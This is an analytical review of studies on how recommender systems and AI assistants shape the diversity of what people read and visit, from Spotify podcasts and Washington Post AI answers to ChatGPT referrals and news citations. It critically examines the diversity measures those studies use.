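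Individual diversity showed no consistent change, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one, since most buyers bought a single item during the two weeks. The measure was also insensitive, because Lee and Hosanagar calculated each person's Gini coefficient across all 963 of the shop's subcategories at the level they analysed. For someone who spreads purchases equally over $k$ subcategories, the coefficient is $1 - k/963$. Doubling a person's range from one subcategory to two lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.998.

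The two measures moved in opposite directions most clearly for films, where individual genre diversity rose and collective genre diversity fell. Both changes were statistically significant. The purchase-based panel led more people to buy across genres, but many of them bought from the same one. Comedy, the top genre in that group, had a market share 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the top genre in the control group. Only 993 people bought films in the experiment, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But a similar pattern appeared across the shop, where the best-selling subcategories gained market share and customers combined them with a wider range of other subcategories.

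The panels increased sales of products at every level of popularity compared with the control group, but popular products gained more. A measure based on shares, such as entropy or the Gini coefficient, would show this as a loss of diversity. A small publisher's survival could depend on whether it is losing visitors or only growing more slowly than others, so a study of assistants would need to report total visits as well as shares.

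Recommenders that don't rely on sales records may behave differently. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) found no sign that personalisation was splitting internet users into groups with little in common. It appeared to widen people's interests. Lee and Hosanagar summarise the study as evidence on content-based recommenders, which match the attributes of products, such as author or genre, to what a customer already likes. In their summary, total sales became more diverse and customers' purchases overlapped more. This resembles the case where the four newspaper readers all move to the same eight sources.

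### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the opposite of the retailer's pattern. Their experiment ran for two weeks in spring 2019 and covered 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw podcasts that a neural network chose using each person's music history and demographic details.

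Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the personalised group had 11.5% lower average individual entropy, calculated over 13 categories such as comedy and true crime.

The direction of this result depends on which users are included in the average. Across all users, entropy rose by 21%, because people who play nothing score zero and personalisation led many of them to start listening. Comparing only listeners can also mislead, because those drawn in by personalisation may differ from those who would have listened anyway. Holtz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and found that their entropy also fell.

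It is harder to say how much narrower these people's listening really was, because podcasts can carry several category tags and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among them. Someone who plays a single podcast tagged as comedy, education and family therefore appears to have listened to three categories. Holtz and colleagues could not rule out that some of the measured fall came from the personalised lists containing podcasts with fewer tags.

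They report that "aggregate diversity" rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. But this figure measures how far each listener's mix of categories lies from the average mix, so it is closer to the between-user factor (beta) than to collective diversity. If every listener divided their time equally among all 13 categories, it would be zero, even though their combined listening would be as varied as possible.

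An appendix gives a measure of the pool itself, the Gini coefficient among the 1,000 most-played podcasts. It fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening became less concentrated. Individual diversity fell, collective diversity rose and listeners became less alike, which is the filter-bubble pattern. The two figures cannot be combined into an exact value for beta because the individual result concerns categories and the pooled one concerns podcasts.

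The changes were concentrated in the part of the app that contained the shelf. Individual entropy in the treatment group was 17.7% lower there and 3.3% lower elsewhere in the app. The effects quickly shrank or disappeared after the experiment ended. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Claussen and colleagues on an online news site, in which personalisation reduced individual diversity, including in parts of the site that were not personalised.

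### Which designs produce which pattern?

Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast between their results and the retailer's to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The choice of control group probably matters at least as much. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw lists of popular podcasts that were identical for everyone in the same demographic group.

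| Study | System | Compared with | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar (simulation) | Standard collaborative filter | No recommendations | Fell | Fell |
| Fleder and Hosanagar (simulation) | Filter that marks down popular products | No recommendations | Rose | Fell |
| Lee and Hosanagar (films) | Collaborative filter | No recommendations | Rose | Fell |
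| Hosanagar and colleagues | Content-based recommender | Not a randomised experiment | Rose | Rose |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised list | Lists of popular podcasts | Fell | Rose |

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, whether a recommender concentrated sales depended on what it replaced. A list of the five best-selling products raised the Gini coefficient to 0.85, higher than either collaborative filter did. The standard filter raised it to 0.81, so it would concentrate sales if it replaced no recommendations but spread them out if it replaced a best-seller list. An assistant's effect could likewise depend on what people used before.

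The best predictor of a fall in collective diversity is whether the system uses popularity as a signal. Collaborative filters learn from what has already sold, and they concentrated sales in both the simulation and the field experiment. How often the system updates should matter too, because the feedback occurs only if new purchases influence later recommendations. The retailer's system recalculated its recommendations every three days. Spotify fixed its lists before the experiment began, so a podcast that did well in the first week could not move up in the second. A longer experiment with regular updates might have found that listening spread less across podcasts, or not at all.

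Personalisation moved collective diversity in different directions depending on what information about people it used. A list based on someone's own tastes tends to keep them within those tastes and separate them from people with other tastes, as on Spotify. A list based on what similar customers bought can introduce someone to things they wouldn't usually choose, but it recommends the same things to similar people.

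Catalogue size limits how diverse the pool can be, but none of the field studies varied it. In the simulation, changing the number of products changed the size of the effects but not their direction. A large catalogue may help little if the recommender lacks data on most of it. Customers in the retail experiment viewed or bought 82,290 different products in two weeks but bought only 12,976, so a system that learns from purchases has far fewer products to choose from than one that learns from views. This may be one reason the purchase-based panel concentrated sales more.

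A recommender can also promote only a small part of a large catalogue. Spotify's control lists covered 17 countries and six age groups. With two genders, that makes 204 groups. At ten podcasts per group, the shelf could promote at most 2,040 podcasts, however many the service carried. The real number must have been lower, since similar groups often like the same podcasts.

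## What happened when newspaper readers were shown AI answers?

In October 2024 The Washington Post began adding AI answers to the search pages of randomly chosen readers. Lee and colleagues analysed the experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Every article came from the same newspaper, so diversity is measured by topic rather than by source. With AI answers, the average reader's effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the whole audience's rose from 44.4 to 46.4.

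Individual and collective diversity therefore both increased. As with the recommender systems, we can't tell from this alone whether people became more alike. The Post's readers had more topics in common, but most of that increase comes from counting an answer on the screen as something the reader consumed.

### One archive, two search pages

The experiment ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. When someone first used the site's search box, the Post assigned that person's browser to one of two groups. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of matching articles. The 10,922 readers in the treatment group saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five Post articles that it cited. Both groups searched the same archive with the same retrieval software.

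On the last day of the experiment, the Post launched the tool publicly as "Ask The Post AI". According to the launch announcement, quoted by Price (2024) in *Experimental Research Tools*, the tool used Post articles published since 2016 and gave no answer if it did not readily find a relevant article.

The Post did not disclose its assignment code or the intended split between the groups, and the share of readers in the treatment group varied from day to day. Lee and colleagues therefore compared treatment and control readers who had first searched on the same day. The groups also differed slightly before anyone searched. For example, 64% of control readers and 60% of treatment readers had entered the site through its home page. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the main estimates for individual readers.

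A further risk was that data cleaning could have made the groups less comparable. Lee and colleagues removed apparent bots and readers whose first query they could not reconstruct, which excluded 24% of the control group and 17% of the treatment group. One sign of a bot was a repeating pattern of searches, and AI answers might change how people search. There is little sign that the cleaning made the groups less comparable, since readers' recorded characteristics predicted their group about as weakly afterwards as before.

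### From articles and answers to topics

Lee and colleagues classified what people read using a topic model, software that groups texts by subject. It sorted 370,654 archived articles into 62 topics, such as "Housing & Real Estate" and "Israel & Palestine". The researchers dropped four outside the study's scope, including routine weather forecasts, and kept 58. An article can belong to several topics. If it is 60% about politics and 40% about economics, opening it adds 0.6 to the reader's consumption of politics and 0.4 to economics.

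Lee and colleagues inferred an answer's topics by averaging the topic shares of the articles it cited. If an answer cites the article above and another that is entirely about politics, it counts as 80% politics and 20% economics. The method gives every cited article equal weight, even if the answer took nearly everything from one of them. They counted each appearance of an answer on a reader's screen the same as opening one article.

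### Wider reading, and more of it in common

Lee and colleagues also wanted to know how much readers encountered subjects that many others also encountered. They took the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the control group and called consumption of these topics "shared information".

| | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
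| Effective number of topics, whole audience | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Audience's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Total consumption per reader (one article or answer = 1) | 1.36 | 2.48 |
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% |

Shared information per reader rose by 69%, and consumption on the other 44 topics rose by 95%. So the 14 widely read topics reached more people, but their share of all consumption fell from about 50% to 46%. This was possible because AI answers added to people's reading more than they replaced it. Readers opened 19% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each person opened about 5% more articles.

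The answers also changed what people did after searching. In the control group, 53% of searches led directly to an article from the ordinary list, compared with 32% in the treatment group. Another 14% of treatment searches led to an article that an answer had cited, and 22% were followed by another search, compared with 10% in the control group. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit.

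It is less clear why consumption moved towards less popular topics. Readers with AI answers did not ask about more obscure topics, and if anything their queries were about slightly more popular ones. The articles cited in the answers and the ordinary results for the same queries had the same average popularity rank, 19.4, where 1 is the most popular topic and 58 the least. But the articles that control readers opened were on more popular topics, with an average rank of 17.8. People may click on the more popular topics in a list of results, whereas an AI answer shows them the full mix without a click. This explanation is tentative because the data included both the cited articles and the ordinary results for only a minority of searches, and because control readers also reached articles by browsing the site.

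Individual and collective diversity still rose when Lee and colleagues excluded political topics. Political news could have dominated the results because the US presidential election took place two days before the experiment ended.

### Did readers become more alike?

With AI answers, the average reader's source diversity grew by 21%, but the whole audience's grew by only 5%. Dividing the audience's diversity by the average reader's gives a between-user factor (beta) of roughly 9.7 without AI answers and 8.4 with them. This suggests that readers' sources became more alike even though the audience's total range widened.

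The ratio is rough because Lee and colleagues averaged effective numbers rather than entropies, and because the individual figure excludes readers with fewer than two articles or answers. In the control group, 30% of readers had at least two, compared with 61% in the treatment group, where one answer and one click were enough.

To check whether individual diversity rose only because people consumed more, Lee and colleagues randomly picked two items that each reader had consumed. The effective number of topics was still higher with AI answers, at 4.67 compared with 3.71. However, answers and articles are not quite comparable, because one answer can combine the topics of five articles.

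The small number of categories also makes convergence more likely to appear. With 58 topics, the audience's effective number cannot exceed 58, and it was already 44.4 without AI answers. To keep beta constant while individual diversity grew by 21%, the audience's effective number would have had to reach almost 54, which would require interest to be spread almost evenly across all 58 topics. A study that counted thousands of websites would leave much more room for individual and audience diversity to grow together.

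Lee and colleagues also compared readers in pairs, using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for two people with no topics in common to 1 for two people with the same mix. The average more than doubled, from 0.026 to 0.068. But a pair scores zero if either person has no measured consumption, and AI answers raised the share of readers with some from about 60% to 89%. Both members therefore had some in about 36% of control pairs and 80% of treatment pairs. Among those pairs alone, average similarity works out at about 0.070 without AI answers and 0.086 with them, a rise of about a fifth.

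Even the direction of this smaller change is uncertain. Lee and colleagues report that, among pairs of people who both consumed something, similarity rose when an article could be split between topics but fell when each article was assigned to only one. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that more people received something on the same subjects, but much weaker evidence that existing readers' interests became more similar.

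### How much should an answer count?

The apparent convergence also depends on how the study counts answers and classifies their topics. The ratios in the last column have the same weaknesses as the one above.

| What counts as consumption | Average reader's effective number of topics | Whole audience's effective number of topics | Rough beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened articles and displayed answers (main analysis) | 4.58 to 5.55 | 44.4 to 46.4 | 9.7 to 8.4 |
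| Opened articles only | 4.58 to 4.61 | 44.4 to 45.3 | 9.7 to 9.8 |
| Articles and answers, with answers classified by their own text | 4.58 to 8.80 | 44.4 to 46.6 | 9.7 to 5.3 |
| Articles and answers, with a second topic model of 72 topics | 5.74 to 6.06 | 54.0 to 55.5 | 9.4 to 9.2 |

If only opened articles count, individual diversity barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The audience's range still widened, with no sign of convergence. The links in the answers probably contributed to this. In the treatment group, the effective number of topics was 46.6 among opened articles that an answer had cited and 44.7 among other opened articles. The links could have led different readers to different subjects without making any one reader's selection much broader.

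At the other extreme, classifying answers by their own text almost doubles individual diversity and makes readers look far more alike. This may be because a short answer gives the topic model little text to work with, so the model spreads its estimate over many topics. Two estimates spread this way would also resemble each other, whatever the answers were about. With the second topic model, which Lee and colleagues produced by changing the random starting point, individual diversity rises much less and beta hardly falls. In all four versions, the audience as a whole covered slightly more topics with AI answers, an increase of between one and just over two effective topics.

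Counting only opened articles would miss whatever people learned from the answers, but giving a displayed answer the same weight as an article seems generous. Answers made up 42% of the treatment group's measured consumption but only about 6% of the words in the articles and answers that people opened or saw. Lee and colleagues found that the main results held when an answer counted as half an article. By length alone, it would count as roughly a tenth of one. Length is an imperfect measure too, since people may read all of a short answer but only two paragraphs of a long article.

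The experiment did not record whether anyone read the answers. Time on search pages rose from 105 to 167 seconds per reader, partly because people searched more often, but time per search also rose, from 60 to 74 seconds. That fits with people reading the answers, though they could also have been looking through the links. In Indignity's *The Washington Post burns its own archive*, published a month after the launch, a journalist looking for the paper's coverage of Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's choice for defence secretary, describes scrolling straight past the AI summary, which the experiment would have counted as consumption.

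The measure would not have counted the headlines in the ordinary list, although readers can also learn from those without clicking. A control reader who scanned ten headlines and left counted as consuming nothing, while a treatment reader who did the same counted as consuming one answer. Some of the increase in shared information therefore comes from how consumption was defined.

### Would other assistants have the same effect?

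The Post kept its ordinary search results below the AI answer. An assistant that replaces the list might have a different effect, as Allu and Kagan (2026) found in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* Their experiment used a catalogue of several thousand live events in New York City, and participants had a chance of winning tickets to the event they chose. Some searched with conventional filters, some with a chatbot alone, and some with filters plus an AI search box.

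People who had only the chatbot could not see which types of event were available, so they guessed what the catalogue contained, searched too narrowly and often asked for things it did not have. The group with both the chatbot and the filters valued their chosen events about 22% more than the chatbot-only group did, while adding the chatbot to the filters made no significant difference. Allu and Kagan studied the quality of people's choices and did not show how those choices were spread across the catalogue. Their results do suggest how a chatbot could narrow what individuals find even when it can search everything.

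The Post's tool has also changed since the experiment. It was available as a standalone search page in 2024, according to Axios' *Time launches new AI agent* (2025). By mid-2026 the Post was putting a chatbot inside all its articles and preparing to supply it to other publishers, according to Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*. Someone who asks a question while reading an article has already chosen a subject, so the answer may broaden their reading less than an answer on a search page would.

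If many readers of a popular article select the same suggested question, they may also all receive much the same answer. Kara Chiles, USA Today's senior vice president of product management, told Straight Arrow that most users of the newspaper's similar chatbot stick with the questions it suggests. The Post experiment could not measure this effect because its readers typed their own searches.

On Google, AI answers reduced visits to other websites, and unlike at the Post, people didn't make up for this by searching more. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews from the results page. In searches that would normally trigger an overview, people clicked unpaid links to other websites 0.61 times per search when the overview was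 hidden and 0.38 times when it was visible, which is 38% less. They searched equally often in both cases.

Clicks can fall without becoming more concentrated. When an overview appeared at the top of the page, the highest-ranked results lost the most visits. If those results mostly belonged to large websites, the remaining visits could be spread more evenly, even though publishers as a whole received fewer.

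Users of general-purpose chatbots may also be less likely to click at all. Arc XP's *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 4% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news source, compared with 19% for search. Arc XP is the Post's technology arm and used the figures to promote its chatbot to other publishers. If the figures are right, chatbot users get most of what they read from the answers themselves, so the choice between counting answers and counting visits matters even more for general-purpose chatbots than it did at the Post.

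The Post experiment cannot show what third-party services do to source diversity. All its articles came from one publisher, so each reader and the audience as a whole had only one source, with or without AI answers. Lee and colleagues warn that third-party services can cover a broad range of topics while drawing on a concentrated set of publishers. An assistant could cover all 58 topics while taking every answer from the same two news agencies. Conversely, two people whose consumption overlaps entirely on "Israel & Palestine" may have read different articles, with different facts and opposing views.

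## Do ChatGPT users visit a narrower range of websites?

Using HHI, Shi and colleagues found that visits from ChatGPT cover a wider range of websites than visits from Google when US households are pooled, but not within individual households. They used browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 and measured only the links people followed. About 95% of ChatGPT sessions led to no recorded visit. Two other studies looked at people's wider browsing after they started using an assistant. One found that they visited more websites, and the other found less traffic to small websites.

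### Finding referrals in browsing records

The records come from the market-research company Comscore, which logs web requests from desktop computers in a panel of households. Between 168,000 and 238,000 households were active each month. During this period OpenAI launched ChatGPT Search, which retrieves web pages to use in an answer. Paying subscribers got it in October 2024, free users with accounts in December, and everyone else in February 2025.

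Comscore records web addresses and times, but not what people type into ChatGPT, so Shi and colleagues identified conversations from the addresses a browser requests when someone opens a conversation. They counted repeated loads of the same conversation as one session unless more than an hour passed between loads.

Shi and colleagues counted a visit as a referral if the browser reported that the user came from ChatGPT or Google. They assigned each referral to the household's most recent conversation or query. After they excluded sign-in pages, technical services and other search engines, 168,111 referrals from ChatGPT and 31.5 million from Google remained. These totals omit visits where someone copied a link from an answer and pasted it into the address bar, because the browser then reports no origin.

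### Wider for the population, not for the household

Google's pooled HHI of 0.0191 was 3.47 times ChatGPT's 0.0055. Two randomly chosen referrals lead to the same website about 1 time in 52 for Google and 1 time in 182 for ChatGPT. Google's referrals were more concentrated in every set of websites Shi and colleagues examined, with the ratio ranging from 1.87 among the top 100 destinations to 4.86 among websites with at least five referrals from each service.

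For individual diversity, Shi and colleagues calculated the HHI of each household's referrals in each week. The ordinary index cannot fall below $1/n$ when someone visits $n$ websites, so a household with two websites scores at least 0.5 however evenly it divides its visits, while one with ten can score 0.1. To remove this floor, they used a normalised version:

$$H^* = \frac{\text{HHI} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

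The measure is zero whenever all the websites have equal shares and approaches 1 when one website accounts for nearly everything. With a single website the formula divides zero by zero, so the researchers dropped those cases.

| Minimum referrals from each service in the week | Google, average $H^*$ | ChatGPT, average $H^*$ | Estimated difference, same household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
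| 5 | 0.075 | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.130 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.159 | 0.063 |

The last column adjusts for lasting differences between households and for changes from week to week. The differences at five or more referrals are statistically significant.

The equality in the first row is weak evidence that the services have the same effect on light users, because the index can hardly differ between services at this volume. A household that follows two links to two websites must score zero, and one that follows both links to the same website drops out.

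Normalising also removes the number of websites visited, which is part of what individual source diversity is supposed to measure. A household that divides its visits equally between two websites scores zero, and so does one that divides them equally among twenty. The figures therefore show only how evenly households spread their visits over the websites they reached. A household that followed ten ChatGPT links to one website, the narrowest case possible, is missing from the comparison.

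### Do different households go to different specialist sites?

Suppose four households each follow ten links from Google and ten from ChatGPT. From Google, every household makes four visits to YouTube, three to Amazon, two to Reddit and one to Wikipedia. From ChatGPT, each household makes eight visits to one specialist website, such as a programming manual or a medical journal, and two to another, and no two households visit the same website. The ordinary HHI for each household is 0.30 with Google and 0.68 with ChatGPT. When the four households are pooled, it is still 0.30 with Google but falls to 0.17 with ChatGPT. Each household's visits are more concentrated with ChatGPT than with Google, but the pooled visits are less concentrated because the households have no ChatGPT websites in common.

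The kinds of website people reached fit this explanation. A larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's went to reference sites (by 13.1 percentage points), online tools (8.8), academic research (5.4) and sites for software developers (4.7). Social media's share was 15.7 points smaller. Reddit, Amazon and TikTok were among the large websites that got relatively more of their referrals from Google. But Shi and colleagues did not directly measure how much any two households' destinations overlapped, and other things could produce the same numbers.

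The most obvious problem with comparing ChatGPT and Google is that people use them for different tasks. To get some idea of the task, Shi and colleagues looked at the other websites a household visited within fifteen minutes of using each service. Households visited reference sites and tools more often around ChatGPT use than around Google use, and news and games less often. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a programming error and uses Google to find a video will reach different websites even if both services would have given the same links for the same question. The concentration figures do not adjust for this. People also use some Google searches to reach a website they already have in mind, which sends many of them to the same few large sites.

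The higher concentration within households could come from an unusual group of users. The comparison at ten or more referrals uses 3,721 observations, compared with 35,644 at two or more. A week in which a household follows ten links from ChatGPT is exceptional, and the household may be working on a single project that keeps taking it back to the same manual. Because the comparison is within households, a general preference for a few websites can't explain the result, but a difference in what the household used each service for can.

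Most households supplied very little data on ChatGPT. All of its referrals came from about 14,500 households, which averaged 12 each over ten months. For Google, the average was about 119, across some 264,000 households. A dozen visits are weak evidence of the range of websites a household would reach if it used ChatGPT as heavily as Google.

### What happens to the rest of people's browsing?

ChatGPT produced about 0.5% of the two services' combined referrals. Even if each of those referrals had gone to a different website, the range of sites that the population reached through the two services would hardly have changed. At that scale, an assistant can affect people's overall browsing much more through the searches it replaces than through the links it provides. This may have changed since. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 report that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth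 of Google's.

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,041 Comscore panellists from November 2022 to October 2023. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind assistants.) Assistants did not generally provide links yet, so almost any effect the study found comes from replacement. It defined adoption as the first of three consecutive weeks in which someone used an assistant, and compared each group of adopters with people who adopted later.

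Padilla and colleagues estimate that searches fell gradually after people adopted ChatGPT, and that from about week 20 they were down by 7.1 a week from an average of 32.7, or 22%. Traffic to websites outside the 1,000 most visited fell by 488 requests a week from an average of 1,105, or 44%, while traffic to the top 1,000 showed no statistically significant change. If these estimates are right, the smaller websites' share of traffic fell from 26% to about 14%. However, the estimated drop in requests to smaller websites is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 900 a week. Opening one page can also generate several requests, so the number of requests is not the number of visits.

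The likely reason is that large websites depend less on being discovered. Searches consisting only of a well-known website's name did not fall significantly, but questions and other long searches did. Padilla and colleagues also found that adopters used 0.5 fewer education websites a week, from an average of 1.3, which is a fall in individual diversity within one category. The traffic figures leave out news, shopping and email sites, which served as controls for how active people were online, so they don't measure the range of news sources.

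Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that each person visited a larger number of different websites after adoption. They used the same three-week definition and tracked 4,394 Comscore panellists, who adopted between August 2023 and January 2024, for up to 12 weeks afterwards. The increase was immediate and shrank over time, but the number of websites stayed above its earlier level. In a separate analysis, people visited about 2.4 more websites in weeks with one visit to an assistant than in weeks with none.

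Gholami and colleagues do not treat this as proof that assistants broaden browsing. People may start using an assistant because they have taken on a complicated task, such as planning a trip, that would lead them to visit more websites anyway. The comparison uses email visits to adjust for time spent online, but this adjustment would not account for a change in the kind of task.

Both sets of results can be correct. Padilla and colleagues' main effects appear after 20 weeks, when Gholami and colleagues had stopped measuring. A person can also visit more websites but make fewer total visits to small ones, if one-off visits replace repeated ones.

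Timing seems to explain the disagreement, at least for searches. Gholami and colleagues found a short-lived rise around adoption. Among 1,008 adopters in Shi and colleagues' data, weekly searches rose by about 9 in the first four weeks, then fell to 14 below the expected level by weeks 20 to 30, a drop of 39% relative to the average before adoption.

Because these households chose when to adopt ChatGPT, Shi and colleagues also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose, the February 2025 release of ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. They compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. Conventional searches showed no detectable change overall, but fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had previously searched relatively little. It is unclear which websites lost visits as a result, because the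 estimates for different categories of website varied greatly with the statistical method.

Gholami and colleagues also compared people's browsing after using an assistant with their browsing after using a search engine, using data from a browser extension installed by 308 volunteers. The outside websites visited in the five minutes after a query had an HHI of 0.639 for assistants and 0.644 for the same people's searches. Gholami and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that assistants spread people across a wider range of websites, but the difference is tiny and they report no margin of error.

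It also differs in kind from the pooled HHI of Shi and colleagues, who cite it as agreeing with theirs. An HHI of 0.64 is equivalent to fewer than two equally visited websites, which makes sense for one person's next few minutes but not for a whole population's traffic. The measure therefore appears to be individual, and it agrees with the lack of a difference within households at low volumes rather than with their pooled result.

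| Study | What it measures | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Referrals from ChatGPT compared with Google | Similar at low volumes; lower for ChatGPT at five or more referrals | Higher for ChatGPT |
| Gholami and colleagues, browser extension | All outside visits within five minutes of a query | About the same for assistants and search | Not measured |
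| Gholami and colleagues, Comscore | Browsing apart from search engines and assistants | More websites after adoption | Not measured |
| Padilla and colleagues | Browsing apart from search, email, shopping and news | Fewer education websites after adoption | Less traffic to small websites; no clear change for large ones |

None of these studies measured both individual and collective diversity across people's whole browsing before and after adoption, so they can't show which of the four combinations of rising and falling diversity occurred.

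### Most of what people read leaves no visit

Shi and colleagues recorded at least one referral in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. After adjusting for differences between households and weeks, the gap was 29 percentage points. If anything, comparing sessions with queries understates the gap, since one session can contain many questions. In July 2025, the only month with good data on individual messages, a referral followed 1.3% of ChatGPT messages. Over the ten months of the study, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no referral from it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

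Gholami and colleagues report that people visited an outside website within five minutes of 70% of their queries to assistants and 64% of their searches. They counted any outside website, whether or not the assistant had linked to it, so the visit would count if someone asked ChatGPT to rewrite an email and then opened a newspaper's website. The 70% therefore doesn't contradict the 5.4%, which measures how often ChatGPT sends people to another website.

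Visits from ChatGPT to other websites are not a representative sample of what people use ChatGPT for. Referrals were most common when the surrounding browsing was about software development, at 13.6% of sessions. They were among the least common around reference sites, although ChatGPT use was more concentrated there than Google use. This may be because someone checking a date can stop at ChatGPT's answer, while a programmer needs to read the manual. A study of referrals will therefore tend to miss the questions that an assistant answers most completely.

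Some ChatGPT answers have no web sources for users to visit. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) analysed donated chat histories, including those of 310 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, about 6%, though the share was rising. For the other exchanges, the source of the information can't be identified from visits or citations.

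Even when an answer has links, people seldom open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked ChatGPT's references at a rate of about 12% and hovered over them at a rate of about 22%. Hovering can show a reader where a claim comes from without a visit. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI Overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google's referrals in Shi and colleagues' data are therefore also an incomplete record of what its users read.

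The sources behind the answers could be much more concentrated than the websites people visit. Amani and colleagues found that assistants strongly favoured popular pages in their citations, and that some claims in their answers came from pages they had retrieved but not cited. Suppose 5% of ChatGPT users' exposure came from website visits, with the pooled HHI of 0.0055, and 95% from answers whose sources had an HHI of 0.05. Their total exposure would have an HHI of at least 0.045, about eight times that of visits alone.

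## How concentrated are the sources that AI assistants cite?

On news questions, AI assistants usually draw on a narrower set of outlets than search engines do, and one or two outlets often receive a large share of the citations. Across websites of all kinds, assistants spread their citations about as evenly as search engines do, or slightly more evenly. These findings come from data pooled across thousands of answers or visits, so they describe collective diversity.

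### Visits from assistants to news sites

Shi and colleagues found that, across all websites, visits from ChatGPT were less concentrated than visits from Google. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) found the opposite for news and media sites, using monthly estimates for 8,082 sites from the web-analytics company SEMrush. In 2025, visits from unpaid search results had an HHI of 57 on the scale from 0 to 10,000, the same as if 175 sites had equal shares. The HHI for the five assistants ranged from 166 for Grok (equivalent to 60 equal sites) to 475 for Perplexity (21 equal sites), with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in between.

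The list includes many sites other than newspapers and broadcasters. Academic journals received 10–16% of visits from assistants and 1.7% from search, while newspapers received 6–13% from assistants and 23.6% from search. Because the HHI covers all types of site, a few large journals or institutions could account for part of the concentration.

The largest fifth of sites, ranked by their search traffic in 2022, received roughly 95% of visits both from search and from each assistant. The difference in HHI therefore comes mainly from how visits are divided among these large sites.

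Perplexity's citations have become more concentrated. Their HHI rose from about 260 in the first months with enough data to about 590 at the end of 2025, which is equivalent to going from 38 equally cited sites to 17.

### Citations in answers to news questions

Visit data cover only the links that people opened. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, counted the links in the answers themselves. For *Revealed* (2026), it put 100 randomly generated news questions to four AI tools with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions. On average, 34% of a tool's citations to journalism went to a single brand (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*).

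| AI tool | Most-cited news brand | Share of the tool's news citations | Share of answers that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |

The last two columns rank the tools differently. Of the tools' top brands, ChatGPT's had the smallest share of citations but appeared in the largest share of answers, presumably because ChatGPT cited more outlets per answer. The share of citations is more relevant to concerns about other papers losing readers, and the share of answers is more relevant to whether users have a source in common.

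The BBC did not appear on ChatGPT or Gemini. If people used the four tools equally and each tool gave the same number of news citations, the BBC's share of the total would be 18%, compared with 41% on AI Overviews. A population that uses several assistants can therefore have a wider range of sources than the users of any one of them.

The media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated HHIs from IPPR's figures for each tool's top ten brands. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* compares them with British figures from 2017 for news that people reached directly or through search, aggregators and social media. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these. One large share is enough to produce a high HHI, since the BBC's 41% share on AI Overviews alone contributes 1,681 points.

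Nielsen warns that the data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people in Britain visited, while IPPR's come from 100 questions written by an AI model. Those questions may not match what people choose to read about. The comparison justifies further research, but it can't show how much more concentrated British news consumption would become if people switched to assistants.

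News citations were also concentrated when real users asked the questions, though much less so for some assistants. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains, but only 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models (22.8% went to Reuters alone), compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's.

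The three companies' models also favoured different outlets. Yang compared the models' news citations on a similarity scale where 1 means that two models cited outlets in identical proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

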